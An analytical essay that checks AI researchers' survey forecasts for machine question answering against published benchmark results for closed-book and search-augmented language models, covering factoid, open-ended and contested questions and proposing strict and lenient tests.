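# AI researchers' forecasts for machine question answering, scored against language models and web search systems

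## What the three survey questions ask, and what would count as meeting them

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and several collaborators asked machine-learning researchers when computers would acquire particular abilities. The first round took place in May and June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report that they contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and that 352 answered. The 2022 round went to half the authors at the same two conferences and drew 738 respondents. The 2023 round, by the account in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), took in six publication venues and drew 2,778. A fourth followed in 2024. Katja Grace, the first author on the survey papers,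 wrote in July 2025 that its results "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

Language models are the natural candidates for a question-answering test today. They learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then reply to questions in ordinary language. A model works closed-book when it answers only from what it learned in training. A search-augmented system first retrieves web pages or documents, then composes its answer from them. Either can hallucinate, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. Retrieval doesn't rule this out, because the page may be wrong or the model may misreport it.

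### The three milestones

Three of the survey's tasks concern answering questions, while most are things like folding laundry or winning at poker. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the full wording of all three.

The factoid milestone is to answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question better than "an expert on the relevant topic (with internet access)", using answers from the internet. Its two sample questions are "What is the poisonous substance in Oleander plants?" and "How many species of lizard can be found in Great Britain?"

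The open-ended milestone sets the same standard for questions that are easy to search but need some explaining, such as "What does it mean if my lights dim when I turn on the microwave?" or "When does home insurance cover roof replacement?"

The no-definite-answer milestone requires only "good answers" to factual questions that have no definite correct answer, with no comparison to an expert. The sample questions are what causes the demographic transition (the historical fall from high birth and death rates to low ones), whether the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, is extinct, and how safe it is to see a chiropractor.

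The three questions kept their 2016 wording in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and in the task list for 2022 and 2023 printed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). That paper's preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) mentions minor edits to some task descriptions after 2016, but none of those edits changed these three. The organisers kept every 2016 task in the later surveys, whether or not they thought AI had already managed it, so a question's presence in the 2023 survey is not evidence that AI had yet to manage the task.

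### The wording, condition by condition

On a literal reading of "any", a single everyday question on which the expert does better sinks the claim. In ordinary speech ("ask me anything") the word is more about range: the questioner picks the topic, and what counts is how the system does overall. The rest of the survey leans towards the literal reading. Its translation task covers "most types of text" and one of its Atari tasks only half the games, so the survey's writers had weaker words to hand and used them elsewhere. Still, no finite test can prove a claim about every question. If a system gets through 300 randomly drawn questions without once doing worse than the expert, the most a tester can conclude, with 95% confidence, is that it does worse on fewer than about 1% of such questions. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.)

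For a question to be "easily Googleable", an ordinary query should turn up the answer within the first few results. This excludes trivia chosen because models get it wrong, as well as questions that take an afternoon of research. Search engines now show machine-written answers above the links, and an expert with internet access can open a chatbot, but a model can't outperform an expert who copies its answers. A sensible test therefore gives the expert ordinary search results and no language model, which is presumably what respondents in 2016 had in mind.

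The comparison with an expert is hardest to apply to factoids. If a question is easy to search, an expert with a browser will presumably get it right nearly every time, and the machine can then do no better than tie. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expert is right on 98% of questions and the machine on 99%, and that their mistakes are independent. The machine then wins on about 2% of questions (0.99 × 0.02), loses on about 1% (0.98 × 0.01) and ties on the other 97%. A tester would need about 2,200 questions to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the machine was better. In a test of ordinary size, even an excellent machine would therefore probably do no better than tie overall.

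The question uses the word "better", so a tie does not meet it. Grace and colleagues used looser wording in their 2017 paper, where the caption to a timeline of selected milestones describes each one as AI coming to "achieve or surpass" human expert or professional performance, but respondents were answering the question, not the caption. The question doesn't mention speed or price, so neither would break a tie in the machine's favour. Other parts of the survey do mention them. Its laundry task has a robot folding "as well and as fast" as a shop employee, and its definition of high-level machine intelligence has machines doing every task "better and more cheaply" than people.

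Open-ended questions leave more room to improve on an expert's answer. Asked why lights dim, an electrician in a hurry might write two lines saying that a microwave draws a lot of current and the voltage dips. That may be correct, but it omits the possibility of a loose connection, which would make the dimming dangerous. A fuller answer would be better, so a machine can meet this milestone's standard of "better" outright.

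The phrase "having found the answers on the internet" grammatically describes the machine. A closed-book model doesn't search the internet when it answers, so it fails the condition as written, however accurate it is. One might reply that its training text came largely from the web, or that the phrase allows the machine to search but doesn't require it to. The second reply is stronger, because the hard part of the milestone is the quality of the answers, and a well-resourced lab with an accurate closed-book model could presumably attach a search engine to it in well under a year. A good search-augmented system doesn't show that its model would do well alone, but the milestone doesn't require that.

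The no-definite-answer milestone requires "good answers" but doesn't specify a comparator or a judge. Its sample questions also lack definite answers for different reasons. The last known thylacine died in 1936, but there is no final proof that the species is extinct. Scholars still dispute the causes of the demographic transition. The chiropractor question depends partly on thin evidence about rare injuries and partly on how much risk a person would call safe. A good answer to the thylacine question is "almost certainly, yes", with the reason, but an answer about the demographic transition would be bad if it were that confident. Graders have to decide what "good" means before seeing any answers, and two reasonable graders could set very different standards.

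### The oleander and the lizards

The oleander question is very easy to mark. The poison is oleandrin, a cardiac glycoside, which is a type of compound that disrupts the heartbeat. The plant contains several related glycosides, so "cardiac glycosides" should also count as correct.

The lizard question could be answered with three or five. Great Britain has three native lizard species: the common lizard, the sand lizard and the slow worm, which has no legs and looks like a snake. Three is the usual textbook answer. Wall lizards and western green lizards, which people introduced from elsewhere in Europe, now breed in colonies in southern England, bringing the total to five. The phrase "can be found" arguably favours five, since it covers any species living there, native or not.

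If the expert answers three and the machine answers five, the machine loses under a key of three, wins under a key of five, and ties if the grader accepts both. An answer that gives both counts and explains the difference is better than either number alone, but an automatic marker that checks for one number may reject it. Under the literal reading of "any", a single question like this can decide whether a system has met the milestone.

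### Feasible and achieved

Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", which in the survey means that a lab with resources among the best in the field "could implement it in less than a year". A task can be feasible before any system does it, even if no lab chooses to build one.

A task may be feasible before anyone achieves it. It is achieved when people can observe a system passing a test, but it is feasible as soon as a lab could build such a system. A pass therefore shows that the task was feasible by that date at the latest. If a leading lab built the system from scratch in ten months, the task was already feasible ten months earlier. Labs also keep some systems private, so the first public pass may come well after the first private one.

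A failure is harder to interpret, because perhaps nobody had tried. That explanation is now less plausible for question answering, because the richest labs sell products that answer questions. If those labs spent a whole year trying and their best systems still failed at the end of it, the task was not feasible when the year began. Suppose, with invented dates, that every leading system fails in June 2022 after such a year, and one passes in March 2024. The task then became feasible between June 2021 and March 2024. This window of nearly three years limits how precise any resolution (the decision whether, and when, a forecast event happened) can be.

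### A strict test and a lenient one

*Toward Better AI Milestones*, a Second Thoughts essay on why the goalposts for AI keep moving, says a milestone should be unambiguous, "straightforward to evaluate", and free of degenerate solutions, meaning ways of passing that miss the point. The survey's three questions are ambiguous. They also allow degenerate solutions, since a system could decline every factoid question it was unsure of, or answer every contested question with "experts disagree". A usable test has to rule out those strategies and commit to one reading of each condition. Another tester could defend different thresholds from the ones chosen below.

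| Milestone and reading | Question sample | Human comparator | Grader | Ties and abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid, strict | At least 300 real search queries, drawn at random | A specialist in each topic, with search but no language model | An answer key written beforehand; a second specialist rules on cases like the lizards | Single ties allowed, but no losses and at least six wins; an abstention is a wrong answer |
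| Factoid, lenient | At least 1,000 everyday questions, leaving out those without a single key | A careful person with search | The answer key alone | Accuracy no more than two points below the human's; abstentions don't count if under 5% |
| Open-ended, strict | At least 200 real queries that need an explanation | A specialist in each topic, with search and time to write | Other specialists, who compare the answers without knowing which is whose | Clearly more wins than losses, and no serious error in any answer; an abstention is a loss |
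| Open-ended, lenient | The same | A competent written answer from a specialist or a reliable website | Informed readers, also blind to the source | At least as many wins as losses, with ties set aside; an abstention is a loss |
| No definite answer, strict | At least 100 contested questions across many fields | None | Specialists with written criteria: main positions present, evidence fairly weighed, no false certainty | At least 95% of answers rated good; a bare "nobody knows" fails |
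| No definite answer, lenient | The same | None | Informed readers with the same criteria | At least three in four answers rated good; a bare "nobody knows" fails |

Even the strict factoid test has to allow ties on single questions, because no machine can improve on an expert's correct answer. A machine with no losses needs at least six wins to reach the usual 5% significance level. If experts are right 98% of the time, 300 questions would yield about six expert mistakes, and the machine would have to be right on every one of them. This standard is harsh, but it follows from reading "any" and "better" literally.

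The strict tests for the first two milestones admit only systems that search the web when they answer, while the lenient tests also admit closed-book models. For the third milestone, the survey doesn't require a comparison with people, and adding one would change the question. A tester can still include some specialists' answers, unlabelled, among those to be graded. If those fail too, the grading standard is too strict, because the milestone requires only "good" answers.

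The strict rule dates feasibility to the day a system first passed in public. The lenient rule dates it twelve months earlier, assuming that a leading lab needed no more than a year to build the system with methods it already had. A failed test can rule out only feasibility dates at least a year before the test, and only if the leading labs spent that year trying to build a system that would pass.

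## Testing systems on short factual questions

Published tests of short factual answers are simpler than those in the table above. A tester asks a model questions that each have one agreed answer and checks its replies against those answers. No expert takes part, so the result shows how often the model is right, but not whether an expert would have done better. Only SimpleQA, the first test below, provides anything close to expert results for comparison.

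### Questions that models had already failed

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in late 2024. Human annotators wrote the questions, each of which needed a single answer that wouldn't change over time, such as the winner of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. To score a system, another language model compares each reply with the agreed answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The team checked 300 marked replies and disagreed with the model's mark on two.

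GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong without looking anything up, and declined to answer 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right (28.9%) but also far fewer wrong (36.1%), because it declined 35.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, with 42.7% right.

These scores greatly understate how well the models would have done on ordinary searches. Annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered it wrong. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 95 of 100 ordinary questions correctly. If the tester keeps only the five it missed and three that it got right but an older version missed, the model's score drops from 95% to 38%. Wei and colleagues wanted hard questions because older sets had become too easy for the leading models. One of those older sets, Natural Questions, consists of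 real Google queries, so it matches the factoid milestone more closely than SimpleQA does.

SimpleQA also had faults. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 of its questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates, corrected or dropped bad answers, and gave many numerical answers a tolerance. The original key gave 8,282 as the number of United Nations volunteers in 2019, so a reply of 8,333 counted as wrong, while the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. They then discarded questions that three leading models could all answer, leaving 1,000. The best closed-book score on this set was 55.3%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 50.9%. Claude Opus 4 got only 19.2% right because it declined nearly two thirds of the questions. On those it attempted, it was right about as often as GPT-5 (54.1%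 against 53.8%).

The questions in FACTS Parametric, such as "kevin abstract hometown" and "triphosgene boiling point (°C)", look more like things people type into a search box. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe it as the closed-book part of a Google test suite. They started with questions that many users had shown interest in, chose those on less common topics, and required Wikipedia to support each answer. They then kept only questions that five open-weight models (models anyone can download) had all failed, so this set too is harder than ordinary searching. Three people checked each of its 2,104 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the models' replies. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right and GPT-5 about 56%.

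### A person with a browser

After finishing SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of its questions to a third annotator, who worked from web sources. The automatic marker scored the annotator at 94.4%. The team then reviewed the 56 answers it had marked wrong. Fifteen were actually correct. Seven were incomplete, for instance giving only a year where the question required a month and year, and six contradicted the page the annotator had cited. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions, such as reputable sites giving different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Excluding those 28, the annotator made 13 mistakes in 972 questions, an accuracy of about 98.7%.

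Annotators who take questions on everything from chemistry to television aren't experts on each topic. That hardly matters for most of SimpleQA, because people can search for who won an award without any training in the field. It matters more where sources conflict, since a naval historian might know which of Nixon's dates is right. On the other hand, the 98.7% probably overstates how well people do somewhat, because two annotators had already agreed on the answer to every question in the set, which would have removed many of the questions that people tend to get wrong.

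Even with a generous allowance for this, an expert with a browser would presumably score far above all the closed-book results listed here. A machine needs a search engine to compete with that expert on questions this obscure.

### Why models guess

A closed-book model that lacks a fact could decline to answer, but GPT-4o almost never did. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces such behaviour partly to how models learn from text. Kalai and colleagues show that even if the training text contained no errors, the training objective would still lead a model to produce some. Facts like a person's birthday follow no pattern, so a model that has seen too little about the person can only produce a plausible date. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

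The other part of their explanation is how tests are marked. In most tests a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average and declining is worth zero, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores gets one that guesses every time. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, and *p* is the chance of being right, a guess gains points on average only when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point and 90% with a penalty of nine.

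SimpleQA's main measure, the F-score, reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This equals twice the number of right answers, divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts. An extra guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that is over 20% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

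### What search changes

Copying a birthday from a web page is much easier for a model than recalling it, so search removes many of the errors caused by missing knowledge. Haas and colleagues report that giving models tools leads to "near perfect performance" on SimpleQA Verified, where the best score without tools was 55.3%.

That is the most direct evidence on the factoid milestone, but it is weaker than it sounds. Haas and colleagues don't give a figure or name the models. While cleaning the questions, they used search-augmented models to look for conflicting sources, and removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that point. Many of those were presumably faulty, but this would also have removed some sound questions on which search led a model to the wrong answer. OpenAI had also published the original questions with their answers, so a model with a browser might find the published answers.

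FACTS has a separate search test of 1,884 questions. Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine, Brave, and had another model mark the replies. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% right and declined 4.4%, so it was wrong on about 12%. GPT-5 got 77.7% right. These questions are much harder than the factoid milestone requires, so a wrong answer here doesn't count against a system under that milestone. One question involves identifying three Olympic boxers and adding up their birth years. For another part of the test, the question writers had to avoid questions that the first page of results from a single search would answer, which is close to the opposite of "easily Googleable". The team also left out questions that a smaller Gemini model could answer without searching.

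The test shows that a search engine can add little to accuracy. One large group of its questions takes two steps, such as finding the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. When Cheng and colleagues first tried these questions on the Gemini models then available, accuracy was 30% without search and 38% with it. A system has to work out what to look up first and then use that answer in a second search, while most everyday factual questions need only one step.

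Changing facts pose a different problem, because a closed-book model has no information about events after its training text ends. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu and colleagues (2023) built FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, including some about fast-changing facts and some with false premises, and said they would update the answers regularly. They mark replies for both correctness and hallucination. Their method, which places Google results in the model's prompt, did significantly better than rival search-based methods. The number and order of the results both affected how often the model was right.

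A system with web search can still open a page about a different person with the same name or repeat an outdated figure. It can also misread the right page, as SimpleQA's third annotator did six times. It may cite a page that doesn't support its claim, which a marker won't notice if they compare only the short answer with a key. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues extends to models that search, because a model must still either guess or decline when the search turns up nothing useful.

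### The 2026 models

The most striking figures for the models of autumn 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). They used an automated agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, aiming for questions that only an expert in the field could answer from memory, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models get no search or other tools and are told to answer only when confident, because declining is better than being wrong. In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions and still allows no tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

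*AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the firm's "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partly correct and unattempted ones, so questions the model gets right are left out. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

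The first figure means that Astra gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 59% of the questions it failed to get right. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a rate of 50%. Assuming no partly correct answers, it answers 20 of the other 40 questions wrongly and declines 20. It is therefore wrong on 20% of all questions and on 25% of the 80 it tried to answer.

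The same arithmetic works for any model with a published accuracy. The table below applies it to GPT-5's results from Jackson and colleagues, to the results that Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports on the original questions, and to the two Gemini 4 models' results on version 1.1. The last two columns are approximate.

| Model and test version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partly right |
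|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra, original (2026) | 63% | 51% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, original (2026) | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, version 1.1 (2026) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 (2026) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 37% |

Argon is rarely wrong because it leaves about half the questions without a full answer. Its guessing rate also fell from 15% to 4% when the questions changed, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved (51% to 50%), so rates from different versions of the test aren't comparable. Within the original version, guessing fell sharply from OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (92%) to GPT-6 Astra (51%), with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

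The factoid milestone is about answering easy questions with search, and none of this measures how well the 2026 models do that. A high rate doesn't show that a model would guess when given a page that contains the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a low rate may help indirectly, because a model that recognises that it doesn't know the answer can pass the question to a search tool.

### The verdict on the factoid milestone

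None of these tests compares systems with specialists, as the strict reading requires. The closest comparison is the third annotator's 98.7%, but that person was a generalist working on unusually obscure questions.

High accuracy alone wouldn't guarantee a pass either. With the earlier invented accuracies of 98% for experts and 99% for a machine, the machine would get through 300 queries without a loss only about 5% of the time. A machine with 99.9% accuracy would avoid any loss about 75% of the time, but it would also need at least six wins, and its chance of doing both is about 40%. Nobody has shown that a system meets the factoid milestone under the strict reading, so as of December 2026 there is no defensible date for it. Whether a system could meet it remains an open question because nobody has run the test.

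Under the lenient reading, a system needs to come within two percentage points of a careful person on everyday questions. Search-augmented models had probably reached that level by September 2025, when Haas and colleagues reported near-perfect results on 1,000 questions much more obscure than everyday ones. Their filtering may have inflated those results, and nobody can check the two-point margin directly without a figure. But a system that can find a little-known artist's birth date should have little trouble naming the poison in oleander.

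The lenient rule then allows twelve months for building the system, which makes September 2024 the earliest defensible date. In November 2024, Wei and colleagues described Natural Questions as too easy for leading models, but this is weak support for a date of November 2023 because they didn't compare the models with a person using a browser. Such a person could still do several points better on a set that is too easy to separate the best models. The true date may still be earlier than September 2024. The low scores from before then don't rule this out, because they come from closed-book models on questions picked for their difficulty.

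## Testing systems on open-ended questions and questions without a definite answer

An open-ended question, such as why lights are dimming, can have more than one good answer, so a tester needs a judge instead of an answer key. In most tests, people pick the better of two answers, or another language model marks each answer against a list of criteria. The result depends heavily on who judges and, when a system is compared with people, on who wrote the human answers.

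### WebGPT against people with the same browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only browser. At each step the model read the question and part of the current page, then issued a command, such as running a Bing search, following a link or quoting a passage. After at most 100 commands, it wrote an answer with references, based on the passages it had quoted. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate paid contractors, who had answered about 6,000 questions in the same browser. It also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model rated highest.

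Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so they match the open-ended milestone closely. Judges preferred WebGPT's answer to a contractor's 56% of the time, with ties counting as half, and to the forum's highest-voted answer 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's references, hired new judges and gave them only brief instructions. They consider the comparison with contractors more meaningful, partly because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers.

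The contractors usually had a degree but weren't specialists in the topics, and they spent about 15 minutes on each answer. Before the 2022 survey, WebGPT had therefore done slightly better than a diligent generalist with a browser, but not better than an expert. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, only 54% of its answers were both true and informative. One wrong answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

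### Answers written by specialists

In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) tested a system of the same name that searches 45 million scientific papers and writes an answer with citations. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions about recent work in their own fields and answered them, using ordinary search but no language model. Each answer took just under an hour on average. Sixteen specialists then compared these answers with machine-written ones, and nobody judged their own question. OpenScholar won 70% of the comparisons and lost 23% when it used GPT-4o to write the answers. A version built on a much smaller model won 51% and lost 37%, and GPT-4o without search won 32%. *Nature* has accepted the paper, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

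OpenScholar's answers with GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long as the specialists', which might have impressed the judges. To check, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of them to roughly the length of the specialists' answers and repeated the comparison. The shortened answers won or tied on 75% of the questions, against about 77% for the full-length ones, so length explains little of OpenScholar's lead.

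More senior experts did better against similar technology. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists with an average of 22 years' experience each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words. Three systems that searched PubMed, a database of medical research, answered the same questions. The specialists then judged the answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred the human answer to all three systems' answers in 26 of 50 evaluations. The best system, built on Anthropic's Sonnet, scored about the same as the specialists on correctness (9.12 out of 10 against 9.14) and lower on usefulness (7.34 against 8.14), although neither difference was statistically significant. The specialists scored significantly higher than the GPT-4o system on every measure.

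GPT-4o with search beat junior researchers in one study and lost to senior clinicians in the other. The search systems also differed, since the one in the headache study read only abstracts. The survey's "expert on the relevant topic" could be either a junior researcher or a senior clinician. Having 22 years of practice presumably matters less for a question that anyone can look up than for one about the latest headache research.

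### Physicians with unlimited time

OpenAI has run larger comparisons in medicine with HealthBench, a May 2025 test of 5,000 realistic health conversations that it created with 262 doctors. GPT-4.1 grades the replies, including its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that replies from GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, scored higher than replies written by doctors. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies.

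A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product with its own medical search, and 48.1 outside it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. About a third of the test came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, which probably lowered the models' scores relative to the doctors'.

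OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports the comparison closest to the survey's wording. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, replied to representative health conversations. A separate panel of physicians compared their replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians across its criteria, which included accuracy and completeness, and found fewer failures, such as missed warning signs, in the model's replies. OpenAI was again testing its own product, but this time people judged the responses.

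Physicians reached a similar view in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), which tests a system for patients who have left hospital. They rated all four versions of the system above physicians' answers without knowing who had written each answer. The system's average lead was 16% on completeness but only 7.5% on accuracy. OpenScholar's judges also mostly credited its lead to the range of material it covered. Experts with limited patience leave things out, as the electrician did in the earlier example, and machines seem to gain most of their advantage by including them.

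### Whether the sources support the answers

A reader can prefer an answer without noticing that its sources don't support it. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues tested for this in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024). They used their search system, PaperQA2, to write 240 articles about human genes. Experts then checked 375 statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia articles, without knowing which source each statement came from. In PaperQA2's articles, 13.5% of the statements had a citation that didn't support them, compared with 24.9% in Wikipedia's.

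Some of those citations were just in the wrong place, but 12 of the machine's 171 valid statements (7%) had a reasoning problem, such as a claim that went beyond its source. If such problems occur independently, an answer with 20 statements has a 23% chance of having none, so an answer can be better than the human alternative and still contain a mistake.

Skarlinski and colleagues also gave PaperQA2 and biologists multiple-choice questions about obscure findings. The biologists, who had a PhD or were studying for one, had about a week and full use of the internet. They got 67.7% right and PaperQA2 got 66.0%, effectively a tie. PaperQA2 declined to answer more often, so it was right on a larger share of the questions it answered (85.2% against 73.8%).

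Journalists have been much less impressed than physicians. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. ASIS International reports that the rate of significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's share of the answers, since the overall rate was 45%.

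The journalists applied a fixed standard and had no human answers for comparison. Wikipedia's 24.9% suggests that people's writing would also have failed quite often. News is also a difficult subject because the facts keep changing, and the survey doesn't require a machine to credit the right outlet. The accuracy results are more damaging, because answers with major errors would be bad under either milestone. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* puts the share of answers with major errors, such as invented details or outdated information, at 20%.

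### How graders go wrong

Graders often disagree. WebGPT's judges agreed 73% of the time, and OpenScholar's specialists had an agreement score of 0.68. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions about whether a reply met a criterion and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad.

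Random disagreement pulls a preference rate towards 50%, so it can hide a machine's lead but can't create one. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and the graders make independent mistakes. If they agree 73% of the time, each picks the worse answer about 16% of the time, and WebGPT's measured 56% corresponds to a true rate of about 59%. A bias that all the graders share is more serious, because adding graders doesn't remove it.

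Answer length can produce such a bias. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives HealthBench Professional scores before and after a correction that subtracts about 2.9 points for every extra 1,000 characters. Claude Opus 5 dropped from 67.9 to 57.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 62.4 to 59.1, which reversed their order. If OpenAI's April figures don't already include this correction, subtracting ten points would leave ChatGPT for Clinicians above the doctors but put GPT-5.4, used on its own, below them.

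People without expertise miss errors. WebGPT's main judges checked whether an answer's references supported it, not whether it was true, and Nakano and colleagues found that these judges struggled to spot subtle hallucinations. Judging answers by their references also rewards a system for quoting convincing passages from one side of a dispute. WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question, which would be a serious fault in answering contested questions.

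A model used as a grader may favour writing like its own, or miss the same errors as the model it is marking. Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai warned in HealthDay's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care* that this "may hide errors shared by both model and grader". By HealthBench's own measure, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, about as often as they agree with each other. But in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, model graders ranked the four versions differently from the physicians. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three strong models from different families graded the same HealthBench material, and their verdicts varied. A list of criteria also has gaps, since an answer loses no marks for an invented statistic if no criterion covers it.

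Having judges compare pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own subject deals with several of these problems. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used this method with 149 US physicians, and showed the citations to a random third of them to measure the citations' effect. It compared AI systems only with each other. A test for the open-ended milestone could use the same design but include specialists' answers and separately check individual claims, as was done with the gene articles.

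### Marking an answer about chiropractors

For the no-definite-answer milestone, a good answer gives the main positions, explains how strong the evidence is, and is no more certain than that evidence allows. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that about 70% of HealthBench's criteria reward things a reply should include, and about 30% penalise false or misleading claims. The scheme below follows this pattern to score answers to "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?" A good answer needs at least seven points out of ten and no four-point penalty.

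| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Mentions that brief soreness, stiffness or headache is common | 1 |
| Names the main rare danger: a torn neck artery, which can cause a stroke | 2 |
| Gives both explanations for the link: neck manipulation may tear the artery, or people with a tear may see a chiropractor because their neck already hurts | 2 |
| Explains that nobody knows the rate well, because such injuries are rare and records are incomplete | 2 |
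| Separates neck from lower-back treatment, and mentions people at higher risk, such as those with osteoporosis | 2 |
| Reaches a judgement: serious harm is very unlikely for most healthy adults | 1 |
| Gives one precise risk as if it were settled | −3 |
| Denies any serious risk, or treats it as proven that manipulation often causes strokes | −4 |
| Invents a source or a statistic | −4 |

A five-sentence answer that covers every row except the fifth gets eight points and passes, so this scheme doesn't reward length for its own sake. "Experts disagree, so ask your doctor" gets no points. "Very safe for most people, with one serious injury in five million visits" gets one point for its judgement and loses three for false precision, even if some study reported that figure.

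Physicians may be able to apply such a scheme fairly consistently. Borgohain and Mariathas found that genuine medical uncertainty didn't make physicians more likely to disagree, and that they disagreed least on criteria about hedging (19.2% of cases). But missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement. The chiropractor question doesn't specify the patient or the treatment, so the fifth row rewards an answer that deals with this ambiguity.

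Graders should also see one answer at a time. OpenScholar's judges rated each answer's usefulness while looking at a pair. The published differences imply that they found about 84% of the human answers useful when paired with answers from GPT-4o without search, but only about 58% when paired with answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Both comparisons used the same 108 human answers, so seeing them beside better answers probably lowered their ratings.

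### Dates for the two milestones

Under the strict reading, there is no defensible date for the open-ended milestone as of December 2026. OpenAI's June 2026 comparison comes closest, but it covers only health, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the model searched the web. The panel also still found some failures, though fewer, while the strict test allows no serious error in 200 answers. That condition is very hard to meet. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder. A system with that record would give 200 answers without a fault only about 45% of the time.

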